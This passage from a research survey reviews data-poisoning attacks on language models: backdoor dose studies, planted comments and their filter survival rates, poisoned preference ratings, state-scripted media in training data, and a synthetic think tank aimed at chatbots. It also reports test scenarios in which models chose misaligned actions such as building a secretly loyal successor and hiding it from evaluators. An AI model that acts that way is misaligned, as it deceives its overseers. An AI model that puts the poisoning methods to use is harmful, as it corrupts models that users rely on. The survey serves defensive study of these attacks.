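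Earlier research found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. On pages that accept comments, it would take about 6,300 attempts.

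Both figures are probably too low. The 3.4 per cent covers all pages where the researchers detected a comment system, including any that refuse posts from strangers. In their breakdown by platform, only 23 per cent of pages with comments took posts from people without an account. Counting only those pages raises the 190,000 attempts to more than 800,000. The researchers also couldn't tell from a stored page whether a moderator or spam filter would have deleted the comment. And because they sampled pages that the crawler had already fetched, the estimate depends on the crawler returning after the comment appears.

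Graf and colleagues note that 0.13 per cent is more than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents available for Olmo 3. But the 0.13 per cent figure assumes that somebody comments on every page in Common Crawl that allows comments.

### What the filters measure

The planted text has little to do with why so few pages pass the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The filters score each page as a whole, so a 37-word comment usually passes or fails with the article above it. When the researchers had a language model reword the comments over several rounds to get more of them through, the pass rate did not rise significantly.

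Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found that filters also failed to check the content of text that people had really planted. They studied tools that opponents of AI run to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves fluent text and computer code with deliberate errors, and human annotators found defects in 68 per cent of a sample. The text passed the filters of three public corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, at rates of 13.0, 50.8 and 0.1 per cent. For genuine technical documentation, which much of the text resembles, the rates were 0.3, 55.3 and 0.2 per cent. The filters were therefore reacting to the documents' format and missing the errors, and such filters have no means of separating sincere opinions from paid ones.

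Zhang and colleagues also looked for planted text in real web crawls. They found that in the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three websites running such tools. Two crawls from 2025 contained 36 pages from one of these sites. The researchers searched the corresponding parts of FineWeb, more than 443 million documents, and found one of those pages. This agrees with the 3 per cent survival rate they measured by running archived pages from the site through FineWeb's filters. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) also reports pages from a pro-Kremlin network in Common Crawl. Planted text gets through at low rates, which researchers can roughly predict when they know the filters.

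Researchers don't know which filters the leading companies use for their models, and the rates at which planted text gets through depend heavily on them. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran the same pages through three extractors and then through identical filters. Of the pages that survived, 61 per cent did so with only one of the three extractors. Resiliparse, the extractor in the comment study, is unusually permissive. In *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark for extractors, it let through 22.8 per cent of the passages it should have dropped, against 6.6 per cent for Trafilatura. Trafilatura also lets developers choose whether to keep readers' comments. Leaving them out would exclude most planted comments, but also the genuine ones, in which ordinary people say what they like and what upsets them.

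### Why advertisements fail

Text planted in advertisements seems not to reach Common Crawl, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of pages at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them.

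Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages with scripts running. Most of the advertising slots filled, but 76 per cent of them held a sealed frame whose contents never become part of the page's text. Another 5.6 per cent contained readable text, but it consisted of the advertising network's own suggested links and stray pieces of code rather than anything an advertiser had written.

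The result covers only advertisements that networks place automatically. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers print as part of their own pages. An extractor would presumably treat these like any other article.

### Claims survive machine rewriting

Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how often four kinds of planted text survived this step. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, and passages that repeated an instruction word for word survived in 1.0 per cent. When the planted text paired a harmful answer with a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70 per cent of documents but the trigger in only 6.7 per cent. A plain claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3 per cent.

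Paraphrasing is meant to change a text's wording but keep its meaning. It destroys the cruder attacks, which depend on exact wording, but a claim that something is good or bad can still influence a model after every original word has been replaced. Paraphrasing therefore protects much better against sabotage, which aims to break a model, than against value-targeted poisoning, which aims to change what the model favours or judges right.

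### What planted comments did to models

To find out whether such claims change a model, Graf and colleagues trained five sizes of model from scratch, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They borrowed three pairs of companies from *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which had mixed planted text directly into the training data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company for reasons such as comfort or safety. They used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test. The planted text made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the training tokens.

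For each question, the test recorded which of two answers the model gave a higher probability. The answers were identical except that the company names were swapped. A model with no preference would favour the first company about half the time, and models trained without planted text did so 52 to 55 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations, contained no planted text here.

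| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, after tuning | Share of the 0.1% effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

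Before tuning, the planted text clearly shifted the models' answers. At the lowest rate, the larger models shifted more, but they also read more planted text, because the researchers gave each model training text in proportion to its size. After tuning, little of the shift remained in the two largest models, and what remained is hard to distinguish from noise, since tuned models without any planted text ranged from 51 to 57 per cent. The form of the text also mattered. The table shows results for text laid out as a chat transcript. Text without labels, which looks most like an ordinary comment, shifted the largest model by 18 points before tuning but had no measurable effect afterwards.

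The trend comes from five small models and a single tuning recipe, and it reverses at the largest model, which kept more of the effect than the second largest. This is too little evidence to conclude that tuning protects today's far larger models.

Commenting may also be unable to plant enough text. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, which included some 10,000 planted passages even at the lowest rate, all repeats of the same 40 texts. The same share of a corpus as large as the final Olmo 3 mix would require about 1.2 million comments. At an inclusion rate of 0.13 per cent, someone would have to try to comment on around 900 million pages. If a shift in preference depends on the share of planted text rather than the number of passages, commenting could hardly produce the effects in the table. The 250-document result suggests that the number matters more, but it concerns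 backdoors, and the experiment on preferences did not compare the two.

Preferring one carmaker to another is also a weak stand-in for a moral value. A model probably has no strong view on Citroën and Renault before training on the planted text, whereas many novels, judgments and quarrels bear on whether it is wrong to betray a friend, and developers use post-training to shape a model's answers on such matters directly. The test questions also closely resembled the planted ones, but a model that had absorbed a moral value such as loyalty would have to apply it in situations the planted text had not described. The experiment measured which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability, not how it would advise a user or act on their behalf.

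## How much planted text it takes to change a model's values

Planted text can give a model a backdoor, change its opinion on a subject, or change its disposition, and accounts of data poisoning often treat evidence for one of these effects as evidence for the others. A backdoor changes the model's response only to inputs that contain its trigger. A changed opinion affects every user who asks about one subject, such as whether Citroën makes better cars than Renault. A changed disposition affects how the model acts in many situations, including ones the planted text never described. An author who wants a machine to adopt certain values has to change its opinions or its disposition, but the best-known figure for how much planted text is needed, 250 documents, is for creating a backdoor.

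### Where the figure of 250 comes from

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that it took about the same number of planted documents to create a backdoor in small and large models. Researchers had previously measured planted text as a percentage of the training text, which implied that larger models were harder to poison because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. They then tested whether the phrase made the trained models produce gibberish. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although they made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

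A backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German followed the same pattern, as did one that the researchers planted through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the fine-tuned backdoor worked.

Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, called the planted behaviours low-stakes and wrote that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text.

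The number of planted examples needed also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) used 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model to test a backdoor that makes an AI agent use one of its software tools without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher.

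### Why a rare trigger needs so few documents

A simplified formula suggests why the size of the corpus matters so little for a backdoor. Suppose that a model's response in some context depends on the planted share of the training documents that bear on that context:

planted share = n / (n + m)

The planted share is the fraction of documents on a given matter that the attacker planted. If the trigger is a phrase that nobody else uses, that share is 100 per cent. A developer can add a billion pages on other subjects without changing it, because none of them contains the phrase. The attacker needs only enough documents for the model to learn the pattern.

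Now suppose the question is whether it is wrong to read a friend's diary, and that 50,000 other documents in the corpus are relevant to it. An author who planted 250 documents would supply 250 / 50,250, or about 0.5 per cent, of the documents on the subject. To supply a tenth, the author would need to plant about 5,600. If the developer doubled the corpus, the number of other documents on the subject would roughly double, and so would the number the author needed to plant.

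Real models do not simply count documents, and none of these experiments tests the formula directly. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) came closest in *Layer of Truth*. They continued the pretraining of models with up to 7 billion parameters on a corpus that only restated 52 facts in different styles, with some of the statements false, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the statements were false, and to more than 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were false.

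True statements therefore seem to offer protection, as the formula implies. But the corpus had a fixed size, so more false statements always meant fewer true ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of false statements from the effect of their share. Concrete, widely known facts also shifted more than specialised ones, which counts against the formula because the original pretraining text must have repeated the widely known facts far more often. A view that appears in thousands of older documents may be less secure than it looks if a later round of training contradicts it.

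Some damage is not specific to any subject. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C ε^a

where Δ is the increase, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Such a curve has no threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents.

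Smooth theoretical models predict that a is 2. The poison shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best setting the harm from a small shift is proportional to the square of the shift, so a tiny share of poison should do almost no harm. The exponent in the experiments was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues explain this by supposing that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. Their explanation gives exponents below 2, so small shares do more damage than the smooth models predict. A model's values are probably more like its general quality than its response to a nonsense phrase, because values and general quality both depend on text from all over the corpus, but the experiment did not measure values.

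### Opinions that outlast post-training

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* tested whether opinions planted in pre-training text last through later training. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them planted. The planted text favoured one side in 50 product comparisons, such as HP and Epson printers, and gave the wrong answer to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The bias needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about these comparisons. The researchers then applied instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On questions kept out of the training text, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did.

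The paper also reports that poisoning can persist at 0.001 per cent, but that figure applies only to a gibberish backdoor. The researchers did not test planted opinions below 0.1 per cent. But if the planted text was split equally among the 100 comparisons, each received about a million tokens, or 0.001 per cent of the corpus. In the carmaker experiment by Graf and colleagues, a dose a hundred times larger produced less than twice the shift in the largest model before tuning, so much of the effect may come from the first small amount of text.

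Ordinary safety training removed one planted behaviour, which was complying with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Afterwards the trigger tended to produce incoherent text instead of harmful advice. Safety training covers harmful requests but not printers, so a planted opinion may last mainly because no later training example contradicts it. If so, planted views on questions that developers train for, such as whether to help with violence, should fade sooner than views on questions they overlook.

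*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The researchers planted documents in the training corpus to make an agent run a harmful command in response to a trigger. Some documents showed conversations in which an assistant ran the command, while others stated as fact, in ordinary prose, that the trigger called for it. The models then went through clean post-training that included reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's high-scoring attempts at tasks. When planted documents made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts after training on the prose, and on 3.2 per cent after training on the conversations.

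Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a model's habits of response but does not correct what it has absorbed as fact. If the same is true of values, an essay asserting that people want to be flattered could have a more lasting effect than a sample conversation full of flattery. The carmaker experiment is evidence against this, since text without chat labels had no measurable effect on its largest model after tuning. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which result would apply to a moral claim.

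The 92.7 per cent success rate also depended on a trigger that could appear in the user's own request. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate was 10.5 per cent. In a single series of runs with that string, it fell from 20 per cent at the full dose to 0.8 per cent at a tenth of it. At the lowest dose, 2,500 documents, it was 1.4 per cent, so even ten times the earlier figure of 250 documents was barely enough for a rare-string backdoor to survive full post-training and make an agent act.

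### Text about how AI systems behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a broader kind of change in *Alignment Pretraining*. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate characters, including an AI assistant. If most of its training text about AI systems describes them deceiving people or seizing power, the model may predict the same of itself and act accordingly. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means conduct that goes against what a system's developers and users intend.

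The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text in a stage called midtraining. They left this material unchanged for one model and filtered out most discussion of AI for a second. For each of two others, they added a set of documents written by language models, which made up about 1 per cent of the text in both stages. One set showed AI systems behaving badly when they faced high-stakes decisions, and the other showed them behaving well in similar situations.

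The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the present model's goals and hide this from evaluators. The researchers had generated matching documents for the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, so those scenarios show whether an effect carries over to new situations.

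The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training come from tests in which the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI in the training data | Matched scenarios, before post-training | New scenarios, before | Matched scenarios, after | New scenarios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
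| Web text as it was | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Bad conduct added only at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Good conduct added only at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Accounts of bad conduct, spread throughout training, raised the rate of misaligned choices on the matched scenarios slightly, from 45 to 51 per cent. Both figures are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On the new scenarios, the rate stayed at 40 per cent. Accounts of good conduct cut the rate on the matched scenarios from 45 to 9 per cent and had a similar effect on the new ones.

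After post-training, the harmful effect reversed. The model trained on the extra accounts of bad conduct chose the misaligned action 21 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may give a model a clearer representation of bad conduct, which makes the conduct easier to suppress in post-training. They did not test this explanation, and they could not explain why the same model began to behave better during midtraining, while it was still being trained on accounts of bad conduct.

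Stories of wicked machines made a model's choices worse when researchers added them late in training, although the results above might suggest that such stories are harmless or even useful. In one set of runs, the researchers trained a finished model on a further billion tokens, half of them from the added documents. When those documents described bad conduct, misaligned choices rose to 74 per cent on matched scenarios and 68 per cent on new ones, and the rate stayed above that of the ordinary model after post-training. Adding the documents only in midtraining had nearly the same effect. In both cases the added text came to about 500 million tokens, which is less than a tenth of what the researchers used when they spread it throughout training, and under 0.1 per cent of all the model's training text.

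When a text appears in training can therefore matter more than how much of it there is. Text that comes late is followed by less clean text that could weaken its effect, which fits the gradual fading that Souly and colleagues saw. Developers decide the order of training and tend to reserve the late stages for carefully selected text, and outsiders have little control over the order or the selection. But developers also update models with newly collected web pages, as Churina and colleagues point out, so recently planted text could come late in training.

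Unplanted text also affected the model's choices. Removing most discussion of AI lowered misaligned choices on the matched scenarios by 14 points, which was larger than the increase from adding accounts of bad conduct throughout training. However, the filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents, so this compares removing a lot of text with adding a little.

It is unclear whether the added documents changed a general disposition or something narrower. The good-conduct documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and callousness on a personality questionnaire, but made little difference to broader traits such as extraversion. They also failed to prevent a known problem in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model misbehave generally. Fiction about kind and steadfast AI companions was much less effective than documents about high-stakes decisions. The researchers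 suggest this is because many of the words in a story go to plot and scenery, and because the documents about decisions resembled the test.

The experiment measures how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant, not what it believes people value. In the successor scenario, the misaligned option includes hiding the truth from evaluators. This makes sense only if the evaluators would object, so a model that chooses it may know well what people want. The added documents were also about machines. They gave no evidence about whether people care more for privacy or convenience, and the test included no questions about this.

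The results come from one training run per condition, because each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. The choices were also hypothetical, because the models were too weak to be tested on long tasks that gave them a real opportunity to misbehave.

### Poisoned ratings

The set of ratings used in post-training is much smaller than the corpus, so one dishonest rater can supply a larger share of it. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who adds a trigger word to some prompts and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. They altered 212 comparisons, or 0.5 per cent of a public set of ratings. When the trigger was present, the reward model's accuracy fell from 75 to 44 per cent. Without the trigger its accuracy was unaffected, so an ordinary check would have found nothing wrong.

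Corrupting the chatbot itself was harder. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, Rando and Tramèr had to alter about 5 per cent of the ratings before the backdoor reached the final model. The rater chooses between answers but does not write them, so the chatbot has to produce a harmful answer itself before the corrupted reward model can reinforce it. Fewer altered ratings were enough when training ran longer or the attack covered a single harmful topic.

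DPO has no separate reward model, which removes one of these obstacles. According to *SAFER* (2025), a study of what reward models learn, Pathmanathan and colleagues planted harmful backdoors through DPO by poisoning 0.5 per cent of the ratings, and another group manipulated models by reversing 0.3 per cent of the labels. The PoisonBench benchmark showed a log-linear relation between the poisoned share of ratings and the effect on the model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes this to mean that a small increase in poison can produce a disproportionately large change. Attackers may still struggle to get the change they want, because a choice between two answers influences the trained model less directly than a numerical score would, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out.

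The lowest of these doses again involve triggers or carefully chosen labels. Honest raters never use the trigger word, so a rater who adds it has no honest ratings to outweigh. But a rater who wants the chatbot to flatter everyone has to outweigh honest ratings of similar answers, just as an author with a view on diaries has to outweigh other documents. Half a per cent is therefore a poor guide to what it would take to shift a chatbot's values for all users.

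Some newer training uses a fixed rule, rather than people's ratings, to check each answer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this leaves no preference labels to poison. Such rules can check whether a sum is right or a program runs, but none exists for whether a reply to a grieving user was kind. Developers still need judgments from people or other models on the questions where values matter most.

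It is also uncertain how easily an attacker could become a rater. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, reports that developers gather preference data from large online workforces. It describes an attacker's access to such a workforce as a premise, "not a verifiable fact".

### The doses compared

In the table, "points" are percentage points, and percentages of text refer to training tokens unless the entry states otherwise.

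| Study | What the researchers planted | Largest model | Dose | Effect before clean post-training | Effect after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Backdoor: gibberish | 13 billion | 250 documents (0.00016%) | Worked at every size; 100 documents failed | Not tested |
| *SilentCall* | Backdoor: hidden use of a tool | 4 billion | About 1,000 fine-tuning examples | Usually worked; fewer than 750 never did | Not reported |
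| Hu and colleagues | Backdoor: harmful command | 4 billion | 0.1% | Low until the model learned the chat format | 92.7% of prompts with an everyday trigger, 10.5% with a rare one |
| Hu and colleagues | The same, rare trigger | 4 billion | 2,500 documents (0.0005%) | Low, as above | 1.4% of prompts |
| *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* | Opinions on products and facts | 7 billion | 0.1% across 100 comparisons | Seen in sample answers | Bias persisted |
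| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company | 1.3 billion | 0.001% to 0.1% | 11 to 19 points | 2 to 3 points, close to noise |
| Churina and colleagues | False facts | 7 billion | 10% to 100% of a narrow later corpus | False answer preferred 5% to 64% of the time | Not tested |
| Tice and colleagues | Bad AI conduct, throughout | 6.9 billion | About 1% | 6 points worse; none on new scenarios | 13 points better than the ordinary model |
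| Tice and colleagues | Bad AI conduct, at the end | 6.9 billion | Under 0.1% | 29 points worse | 9 points worse |
| Tice and colleagues | Good AI conduct, throughout | 6.9 billion | About 1% | 36 points better | 24 points better |
| Rando and Tramèr | Backdoor: harmful answers | 13 billion | 0.5% of ratings; 5% of ratings | 0.5% corrupted the reward model | 5% needed to reach the chatbot |

The difference between the two amounts of planted text is larger than it looks from the percentages. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 1 per cent would be 100 billion, roughly 240,000 times as much. One person could write 420,000 tokens, but only a developer or a very large campaign could supply 100 billion.

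None of the pretraining experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger. Experiments on commercial models have relied on fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues used it to plant backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested fine-tuning data meant to steer the sentiment of GPT-4.1 and three other models towards a chosen target. The experiments on small models give conflicting evidence about what to expect at larger sizes. The agent backdoor grew stronger with every increase in size, while preferences for carmakers mostly survived tuning less well in larger models.

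Most of the experiments also used simpler post-training than leading developers do, without lengthy reinforcement learning or written principles. None of them, at any size, planted claims about what people value and then checked both what the model said people wanted and how it treated people.

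## Governments and paid campaigns that write for AI systems

Governments have long filled newspapers and websites with text that favours them, and developers have trained models on it. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues followed such text from the Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party into training data, then looked for its effects in commercial chatbots' answers. Together, their six studies are strong evidence that institutions outside the AI industry already influence models through what they publish.

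### Scripted news in the training text

The researchers used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The larger contains 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, which the central government directed party and commercial papers to print. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

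The first study searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that human readers generally suspected copying. Of about 189 million Chinese documents, more than 3.1 million (1.64 per cent) matched, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3.28 and 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword. Among those that mentioned football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

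Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread elsewhere, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still leave most of the matching text in the corpus. The researchers counted the documents after CulturaX's creators had removed duplicates.

The leading companies keep their training data secret, so the second study tested commercial models for traces of the same text. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced something very close to the rest. They did so for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The articles, or copies of them, were therefore probably in the models' training data.

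### From training text to answers

A model can memorise a slogan without its answers becoming more favourable to the government that wrote it. To test whether the answers change, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. They used up to 64,000 documents for each version, then gave all three the same instruction tuning in English.

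After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to Chinese questions about China's politics that were, almost 80 per cent of the time, more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web text both said it was, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

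The effect survived instruction tuning, whereas planted preferences for carmakers had mostly faded in the larger models that Graf and colleagues tuned. The design of the Llama experiment probably helped it survive. The model had little other Chinese text to outweigh the articles, and it was trained on them last. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that text tends to have more influence when it comes last. The tuning was also in English, so it contained little that could correct an answer in Chinese. The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

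The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer characters with it. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, they too should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered political questions in both languages, and the answers were translated so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. On questions about China, the assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figures for China ranged from 68.8 to 88.2 per cent across four commercial models, and the larger of each company's two models showed the bigger gap.

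The formula for an ideal predictor weighs the possible authors of a passage, which may explain why the language of a question has this effect. A Chinese-language question about the Communist Party resembles the opening of a text by a Chinese author, and much of what such authors publish on the subject is scripted. The same question in English makes other authors more likely.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. The sixth extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its official language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country's government, leaders and institutions more favourably in the local language than in English. For countries with the freest media, the local-language answers differed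 little from the English ones or were slightly more critical. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it does not simply reflect some languages having a more polite tone.

This last comparison is only a correlation. People in countries with little press freedom may write admiringly about their governments for reasons unrelated to scripts. Waight and colleagues accept that each study alone has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six together. They also don't know how closely the Llama experiment resembles commercial training. Most of the tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models at the time of publication and got the same results.

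They believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Officials wrote the scripts to sway Chinese newspaper readers, so they are not strategic authorship. But a government that learns of the effect has a reason to pursue it, and authoritarian governments are well placed to do so. State media can afford to publish without a paywall, while independent newspapers increasingly charge readers, and some have sued AI companies to keep their work out of training data.

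A government can influence an AI model far more directly when it regulates the developer. Waight and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found R1's answers more favourable to China on 99 per cent of their questions, in both English and Chinese.

### Mistaking scripts for public approval

A learner that treats each Chinese article as one person's opinion will overestimate how much people approve of their government. In a hypothetical example, a city installs cameras on every street. Of 100 residents, 60 approve and 40 object, and each posts one page about it. Officials then arrange for 22 more pages of praise. The learner finds 82 favourable pages out of 122 and estimates approval at 67 per cent, when the true figure is 60.

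Censorship distorts the estimate more than scripted text does in this example. If censors delete 30 of the 40 critical pages and nobody adds scripted ones, 60 of the remaining 70 pages are favourable, or 86 per cent. Adding the 22 scripted pages raises this to 82 out of 92, or 89 per cent. Scripts then make up 24 per cent of the pages, about the highest share that Waight and colleagues found for any political keyword. A perfect filter for scripted text would lower the estimate only from 89 to 86 per cent, because no filter can restore the deleted pages.

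Even the surviving pages by real residents are weaker evidence than they look. Someone who objects to the cameras but fears punishment may post praise or nothing at all. Praise then becomes almost as likely from an opponent as from a supporter, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly change the learner's estimate. Silence is just as uninformative when complaints are dangerous. A learner could correct for this with data on how strictly the censors treated each subject, but governments seldom publish that.

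The scripts contain information about the values of the officials who commissioned them. They show what the government wants the public to believe and which subjects it considers important enough to coordinate messages about. These views are easy to mistake for the public's because 88 per cent of the copies are on sites that nobody has identified as government or news sites.

Waight and colleagues measured how favourably models described a government. They did not ask the models to estimate what Chinese citizens think of it, and a model might praise the government in Chinese and still estimate public opinion correctly. If it gets this wrong, the people most exposed to the error are those whose opinions the scripts misrepresent, since they ask their questions in Chinese. For example, an assistant that overestimates their enthusiasm for cameras may help a local official plan more of them without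 mentioning that residents might mind.

### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 journalists found a campaign that seemed to be aimed at machines from the start. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like a think tank that studies antisemitism in the United States. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes it as the work of Piro, a New York advertising firm, with money from Israel. According to Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, the *Guardian* counted 124 reports in nine days, totaling more than 560,000 words, or nearly fourteen reports a day at about 4,500 words each.

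Many of the titles are questions that a person might type into a chatbot. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) gives the example "Who Is the Aggressor in the Israel-Palestine Conflict?", and Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) adds one on whether Israel is deliberately starving Gaza. The site also has a file called llms.txt, which helps language models read its contents. Piro advertises a service called AI Story Optimization. None of the reports names an author. 404 Media concluded that AI had written the essays, but Gizmodo could not confirm this.

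US law requires firms that do public relations for a foreign government to register and disclose their contracts. Piro registered in June 2026 to work for Israel's Government Advertising Agency through the German branch of Havas, an advertising group. Its filing, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), includes a $900,000 work order for a "digital storytelling pilot" on social media. The order covers research, scripts and $400,000 of video production, and does not mention chatbots. The Jerusalem Post found disclosed work orders totaling $1 million, and Novara Media puts the cost of the article campaign at $100,000, which would account for the difference. If Novara's figure is right, the first 124 reports cost about $800 each. Piro was still filing copies of its materials with the department on 4 September.

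One of these, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism* (2026), shows how careful the campaign's writing can be. The report answers its title question in the opening lines, then gives a list of findings, sections headed by questions, an FAQ and a list of academic sources. It repeatedly rejects the conclusion that anti-Zionism and antisemitism are the same thing, although Gizmodo describes the institute's reports as trying to suggest that they are. It describes a strong statistical link between the two attitudes but cautions that the link is a correlation and that the report's main definition of antisemitism is contested.

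A filter for false statements might find nothing wrong with such a page. Any slant would lie in which questions the institute chose to ask, which studies it cited and how often it returned to the same subjects. A learner that treated the report as independent scholarship would give it too much weight as evidence of what disinterested people find important. The site carries a notice at the bottom that Piro distributes the material for the Israeli agency, but an extractor would probably remove the notice before the report entered a corpus.

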